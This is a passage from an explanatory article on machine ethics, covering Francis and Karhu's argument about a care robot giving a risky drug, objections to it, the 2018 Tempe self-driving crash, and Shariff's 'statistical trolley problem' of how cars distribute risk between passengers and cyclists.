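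One could object that the programmer already knows the robot will kill a healthy patient. If the act would be wrong in all three possible cases, not knowing which one will occur seems a poor excuse. Francis and Karhu respond by imagining a separate drug for each patient. Giving Ali his own drug would halve his risk and affect nobody else, like a dangerous operation that is still safer than leaving a disease untreated. The same is true of Bianca and Annabelle, and giving all three drugs has the same effect as giving the original one.

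Another objection comes from the philosopher Johann Frick, who holds that every step of a procedure must be justifiable to each person when it happens, including the steps that a machine carries out. Francis and Karhu answer that machines are not moral agents, so only the human decisions need justifying. But if a doctor could still stop the robot once Ali turned out to be the healthy one, it would be strange to program the robot and then be obliged to switch it off. They mainly respond by limiting their claim to cases where nobody can intervene. They also suggest that if the robot was programmed fairly, it might be permissible to let it continue, just as people honour the result of a fair lottery.

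The argument applies only to people who think giving the drug later would be wrong, since a utilitarian would give it either way. The argument also works best when everyone has the same chance of gaining or losing, which is not true of a care robot programmed for one known resident.

### How often do machines face dilemmas?

Many engineers doubt that such dilemmas matter for driverless cars, which will rarely have to choose whom to kill. LaCroix describes a different kind of failure, the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street. A better answer to the trolley problem would not have helped, because the software kept reclassifying what was ahead, with labels including "vehicle" and "other object", and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

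An event that is rare for one car can be almost certain across a large fleet. Francis and Karhu consider a collision dilemma that each car has a 0.01% chance of encountering. A company with 100,000 cars should expect about ten such dilemmas, and the chance that none of its cars will face one is 0.0045%.

Cars also distribute risk when no crash is imminent. In Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), Azim Shariff, a co-author of the Moral Machine study, gives the example of a car with a truck on its right and a bicycle lane on its left. Driving slightly closer to the bicycle lane lowers the risk of a collision with another vehicle but raises the risk of hitting a cyclist. The difference is negligible on any one trip, but over millions or billions of trips it determines whether more cyclists or more passengers die. Shariff calls this the statistical trolley problem.

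Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving towards the bicycle lane prevents three passenger deaths per billion trips and causes two cyclist deaths. Total deaths fall by one, but cyclists bear a new risk for the benefit of people in cars. Unlike the three patients, the people affected don't all have the same chance of gaining, because someone who always cycles would only lose.

Shariff's example shows that designers can't avoid trade-offs between people, but it doesn't show that Moral Machine answers are the right guide to them. Those answers are about deaths that are sure to happen, while a car choosing its position in a lane adjusts tiny risks and can also slow down. A more relevant test would simulate millions of ordinary trips and compare the risks to cyclists, pedestrians and passengers under different settings. Researchers could then ask people, including cyclists, which distribution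 of risk they think is fair.

The rarity objection is also much weaker outside driving. A care robot could meet a resident who ignores a reminder every day.
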